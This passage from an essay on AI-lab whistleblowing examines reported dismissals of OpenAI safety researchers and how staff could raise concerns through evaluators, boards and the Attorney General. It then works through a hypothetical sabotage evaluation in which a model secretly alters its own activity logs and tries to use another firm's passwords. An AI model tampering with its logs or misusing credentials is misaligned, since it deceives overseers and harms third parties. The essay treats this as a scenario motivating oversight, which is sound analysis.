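Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might have broken a rule about messaging apps but would have kept his job if he had criticized the company less. California law allows for mixed motives, but only where the employee made a protected report. Korbak's conversations with METR probably don't qualify, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. The warnings the three gave inside OpenAI might qualify if they had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the law.

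### The researchers' record

By their account, the three did well on the first few questions. They raised a specific concern, and it reached the company's chief scientist, a director and a senior executive, all of whom could have acted on it. None of the published accounts mentions a report to the hotline or the Attorney General.

If one of them had given a secret model design to a newspaper, this record would not have justified it, because they were still discussing the matter with senior people and had apparently not told any authority. But OpenAI has published no evidence of such a leak, and all three say they stayed within their job mandates. The case is therefore of little help in judging when a breach is justified. It is more useful to the remaining staff for judging whether the earlier, authorised steps are safe.

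### What remaining staff can learn from the dismissals

People do not seem to have been fired for open criticism alone. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Wang's signature on the July letter also does little to explain her dismissal, since 393 of her colleagues signed it too. These facts support OpenAI's claim that it does not fire people for speaking out, but they are also consistent with a company that tolerates criticism until outsiders become involved.

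A different episode is better evidence of whether internal warnings work. Months before the Hugging Face hack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by House Democrats, who cited The New York Times. If the report is accurate, the warning reached people who could act on it, and they responded about the schedule instead of the danger. An employee who gets that response has good reason to go to the board.

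Contact with outside evaluators looks riskier than criticism. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). If he is right, even the person OpenAI chose to deal with an evaluator couldn't tell where the limits were. The limits may have been clear, as OpenAI's account implies, but the company hasn't said publicly what the three did to cross them. Either way, an employee should get written permission that covers the evaluator, the subject and the messaging app.

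Anthropic's rule for sharing information with METR is simpler. When it gave METR "employee-like access" in October, it told staff to share information with the evaluators except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An employee there can tell that they can probably discuss a worrying test result with METR, as long as they don't reveal the model's architecture.

Sam Altman had also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo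 also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms appear in thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

So for most OpenAI staff, the assessors are a weak channel and not a confidential one. They might still correct a technical mistake, if the employee doesn't mind OpenAI knowing about the conversation. But someone who wants to report a broken safety commitment in confidence should go to the Attorney General, and never having approached an assessor shouldn't count against them.

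Wang says she worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise any concerns. These reports come from one side of the dispute, but the fear is understandable when three people lose their jobs without a clear public explanation. Still, the fear doesn't justify going to a newspaper before telling a public authority, because nothing in the case suggests that OpenAI punished anyone for reporting to one.

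### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The disappearing messages are weak evidence against the researchers. Suppose 90% of people who leak secrets over Signal set their messages to disappear, but so do 60% of people who use the app innocently. If an investigator initially thought there was a 20% chance that someone was leaking, finding disappearing messages should raise that to only about 27%. The setting also deleted messages that might have cleared the researchers.

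OpenAI's treatment of other staff would be better evidence. Security staff also questioned other employees, some of whom may have used Signal to talk to outsiders too. Suppose ten employees had broken the same rule in the same way, and OpenAI had fired only its three best-known critics. A random choice of three from the ten would produce that result one time in 120. Companies don't choose at random, and these three may have had more contact with the suspected leaker, but OpenAI would then need to explain why it treated them differently. If it had fired everyone who broke the rule, critics or not, its account would be much more convincing.

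Other records could settle narrower questions. The text of the policy in force in August would show whether it covered Signal, and Balesni's written authorisation, if he had one, would show what he could discuss. Wang says she asked the company to remove her access to the executive's email nearly a year earlier, so the company may have her request on file. Messages between executives could be the most revealing, especially if someone proposed firing the three before security staff had looked at their phones.

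The timing of the dismissals is weaker evidence than it may seem. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that they came two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord, which promised independent evaluation. But the leak inquiry began before the signing, so the accord can't have prompted the inquiry.

OpenAI's public silence also fits either account. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may be wary because Leopold Aschenbrenner's description of why it fired him in 2024 made it look worse. But privacy doesn't explain why it would withhold reasons from the researchers themselves. The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. If so, OpenAI denied them a fair chance to reply, even if it had good grounds to dismiss them.

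A lawsuit could force the company to produce its records, but neither the Journal's report nor NPR's of 18 November mentions one. The researchers may also have signed agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November but had no power to compel a response. Casar and other members of Congress also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August about security lapses, and neither company's answer satisfied him, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

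*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the policies and the dismissal records without publishing any model designs. Until someone obtains those records, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

### An unfinished sabotage test

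Suppose an evaluator works for a large AI developer in California. The company's published safety framework promises that programmers won't use a new model until his team has finished a sabotage test. The test uses 150 tasks to check whether the model secretly undermines the work it does. On 1 March, the company gives a new model to 400 programmers, although his team has run only 60 of the tasks. In three of those, the model altered its own activity logs.

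His own team's records give him reasonable cause to think the company has broken its framework, and therefore SB 53. He is about 70% confident that the model is dangerous and that nobody has dealt with the problem. A person still reviews every change the model makes to the company's software, but the company plans to end this review on 1 May.

| Date | What he does | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Tells his manager about the 90 missing tasks and the altered logs, and asks who approved the deployment | The next day she agrees that the test is unfinished, but says she can't withdraw the model |
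| 4 March | Sends the same evidence to the hotline and quotes the framework's promise | An acknowledgement on 5 March; on 16 March, a note that "the appropriate people" made the decision |
| 17 March | Writes to the board's safety committee and asks for an answer by 26 March | Depends on the version |
| 17 March | Reports to the Attorney General and gives the date of the planned change | An acknowledgement on 18 March, then depends on the version |

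In the first version of the case, the board gives reasons for disagreeing. In the second, it never replies and the Attorney General is slow. In the third, the executive he complains about controls the inquiry and the harm is only days away, so events differ from 5 March onwards. In each version, he considers giving the test records to a newspaper.

| Question | Board gives reasons | Board silent, authority slow | Executive controls the inquiry |
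|---|---|---|---|
| Was the concern specific and supported? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did it reach someone who could check or fix it? | Yes | Yes, at the Attorney General's office | Not through the inquiry |
| What response did he get? | Reasons and new facts | Silence from the board, a question from the state | He lost access to the evidence |
| Could a lawful channel still act in time? | Yes | Yes | Only if it acts within days |
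| Would a leak be justified? | No | Not yet | Possibly, if it is very limited |

### First version: the board gives reasons

On 25 March the committee sends him a two-page answer. The framework allows the committee to approve exceptions, and it approved this one on 26 February because a person would review every change. A separate team has since run the 90 missing tasks and found one more altered log.

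He replies that programmers approve most of the model's changes in under a minute, so the review is weaker than the directors think. On 2 April the committee answers that two people will now check any change to security systems and that it will look at the results again before 1 May.

This channel worked, even though he didn't get what he wanted. He learned that someone had run the missing tasks and that the deployment may not have broken the framework, and the directors improved the safeguards because of what he told them. Suppose directors who had read the record would send an answer this detailed in 90% of cases where he was mistaken and 20% of cases where he was right. His confidence that he was right should then fall from 70% to about 34%.

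In the expected-loss model used earlier, a breach causes a loss of 20 units and has a 30% chance of preventing a harm of 100. At 34% confidence, a leak would reduce the expected harm by only about 10 units, so it would do more harm than good even if he had no other channel left.

The evaluator does have a channel, because the Attorney General can check whether the framework allows exceptions and whether the committee approved this one before the deployment. Evidence that someone had backdated the approval would give him much more reason to distrust the board, but he should take it to the state, not to a newspaper. He can also keep arguing inside the company, or resign and criticize its use of exceptions in general terms.

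### Second version: the board is silent and the authority slow

The company secretary confirms that the committee received the letter, but the committee hasn't answered by 26 March. By 10 April, a lawyer in the Attorney General's office has asked him one question about the wording of the framework and told him she can't predict when the office will decide anything.

He has exhausted the board, but not the Attorney General. The lawyer's question shows that somebody is reading his report, and there are three weeks left before the company drops human review. He should ask her for something quicker than a decision, such as a letter asking the company whether it will finish the test before 1 May.

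Suppose there is a 96% chance that no harm occurs while he waits, a 15% chance that the office fixes a real problem, and a 30% chance that he learns from its questions that he is wrong. With the same losses as before, waiting is worth about 10.9 units, while the delay loses about 0.3, so he should wait.

The board's silence also gives him no new reason to think he is right. At 70% confidence, a leak would prevent 21 units of expected harm but cause 20, so a slightly optimistic estimate could make a leak that does more harm than good look worthwhile. His teammates know the test is unfinished, so he should check his reasoning with them and ask them to join him in a second letter to the committee.

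The verdict could change at the end of April if the company confirms that it will drop human review on 1 May with the test still unfinished, because waiting would then be much more dangerous. He should tell the lawyer the day the company confirms this, and also contact a federal authority if he hasn't already. His position would start to resemble the third version only if they can't act before the change.

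### Third version: the executive controls the inquiry and harm is days away

In this case, the chief technology officer approved the deployment and also supervises the hotline. On 5 March, the investigator forwards the evaluator's report to her. On 8 March, the evaluator loses access to the test records. Two days later, a colleague shows him a new schedule on which human review ends on 15 March. He remembers that the model tried to use another firm's passwords in one task, and he fears that the model will break into that firm's systems once nobody is checking its work.

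He should first ask the colleague who designed the task whether the passwords were real. Test designers often use fake ones, and if these were fake, the most urgent part of his concern disappears. Asking takes a few minutes, and the executive doesn't need to know about it.

If the passwords were real, he can give up on the inquiry, because the forwarded report and his lost access are strong signs of capture. An inquiry can be unsafe for staff even when the person under investigation doesn't run it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the law firm's investigation of Altman gave employees no way to share information confidentially. The board had commissioned that investigation, but a frightened employee could still have had good reason to avoid it.

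The executive doesn't control the Attorney General or the independent directors. On 10 March the evaluator should phone the state and write to a director, asking only that the company keep human review until it has finished the test. The numbers below are invented, and his confidence is still 70%. Suppose a disclosure before the change has a 50% chance of preventing the harm, since the company could easily postpone the change.

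| What he tries first | Chance of no harm while he waits | Chance it fixes a real problem | Chance it exposes a mistake | Value of trying | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a full investigation | 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.6 | 16.8 |
| Urgent calls, then waiting a day or two | 98% | 20% | 20% | 10.8 | 0.4 |

He must therefore make the calls but doesn't have to wait for an investigation. If the director gets the change postponed for two weeks, the employee's situation again resembles the second version. If nobody has acted by the evening of 14 March, he has met the last-resort condition on both the good-faith and the reasonable-prospect readings. He still hasn't met it on the strict reading, because he has not resigned or contacted a legislator, though neither step could help by the next morning.

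Even then, a newspaper is probably the wrong recipient. The firm whose passwords the model tried to use can change them within hours, and he could warn the firm without revealing how the model works or what else the test found. The warning would still be an unauthorised disclosure, and neither of the California sections would protect it. But it would do much less harm than publishing the records and would be more likely to prevent the attack. By De George's standard he might even have a duty to warn the firm, because he has seen documented evidence and the warning would probably work.

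This justification would be weaker if he had known about the 15 March date since 1 March and told nobody until 14 March. Even then, he should warn the firm if it is in danger.

### Acts that remain unjustified

In the third version, exhausting every channel would not entitle the evaluator to disclose whatever he likes. He should not publish the test transcripts, because they show how the model altered its logs and could help an attacker do the same. Copying the model's weights as proof would be far worse, since anyone who obtained the copy could run the model without the company's safeguards. He should also leave out unrelated secrets and the names of programmers who had no part in the decision.

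He must also describe the danger accurately. Saying the company "never tested" the model would be false, because his own team ran 60 of the tasks. Saying it "will" attack another firm would overstate his certainty. Exaggeration might get more attention at first, but it would give the company an easy way to discredit the part that is true.

Secretly disabling the model would be a different kind of act from a disclosure, because nobody could check his reasoning before the model was disabled, and he might damage systems that other people depend on. If he can't in good conscience help with the change on 15 March, he can openly refuse to work on it. His employer would then know what he had done and why, and could still show him that he was wrong.
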